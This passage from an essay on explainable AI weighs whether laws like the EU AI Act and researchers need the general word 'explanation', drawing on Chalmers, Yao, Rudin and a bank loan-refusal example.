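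Supporters of functional sorting can reply that no set of terms could settle this choice, but that general terms make it easier to avoid. If a law requires only that the bank be "explainable", the bank can do whichever job is cheapest and claim to have complied. When the jobs have separate names, legislators can decide who owes which one to whom, as the AI Act partly does by giving deployers and applicants different entitlements, though they still have to weigh the interests of the different groups.

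Yao also reports a principle that could help them choose. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that the law requires explanations only when someone can act on them, because explanations take resources to produce. The applicant can act on the thresholds in her letter but can do little with a list of weights. The principle doesn't always single out one explanation, though, since a regulator could act on the rule about high incomes.

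### Whether laws can do without the general words

Chalmers would set aside a purely verbal question in most disputes, but he makes an exception for law. People may have to settle what "murder" or "marriage" means before they can decide a case, even if they agree about everything that happened. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some applicants a right to an explanation, so a court judging the bank's letter couldn't stop using the word "explanation".

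Legislators can write specific duties without an agreed definition of explainability. Yao cites the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which required documents to state what a high-risk system was designed to optimise, how relevant its different parameters were, and which metrics its makers used for accuracy and robustness. An inspector could look for this information without deciding what explainability is, although people might disagree about what "relevant" means. A law could similarly require lenders to tell each refused applicant at least one change that would have led to approval. Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which he describes as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, from making words more exact for purely practical reasons, and a duty of this kind needs only the latter.

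A law consisting only of such duties would have gaps. The requirement to name one change makes sense for a loan but not for a program that writes a medical report. A general right to an explanation could cover systems that legislators hadn't thought of, and a court could work out what the right requires from the right's purpose. The general word is useful in law partly because it is vague, as long as more specific duties cover the cases that legislators can foresee.

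Researchers can keep the general words as labels for their field. Chalmers says that many different things deserve to be called genes because they play different roles. Biologists can have journals and departments of genetics without choosing among them. Similarly, "explainable AI" can remain the name of a conference or a search term, provided that researchers state in their papers which function they tested.

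But a label also influences what people expect. Chalmers notes that words such as "torture" affect people's attitudes even after someone has listed their separate meanings. "Explanation" has a good reputation, and a company that sells attributions under that name benefits from it. This is why Yao wants to call such methods "AI Model Diagnostics", and why Rudin prefers "summaries of predictions". Chalmers would place both proposals in what the philosopher Charles Peirce called "the ethics of terminology", which concerns what words ought to mean. Even people who agreed on every fact about the methods would have a reason to argue about the names. Researchers could test whether the name affects how much people rely on a method's output by sending some refused applicants a list of Shapley values headed "Explanation of our decision" and others the same list headed "Model diagnostics".
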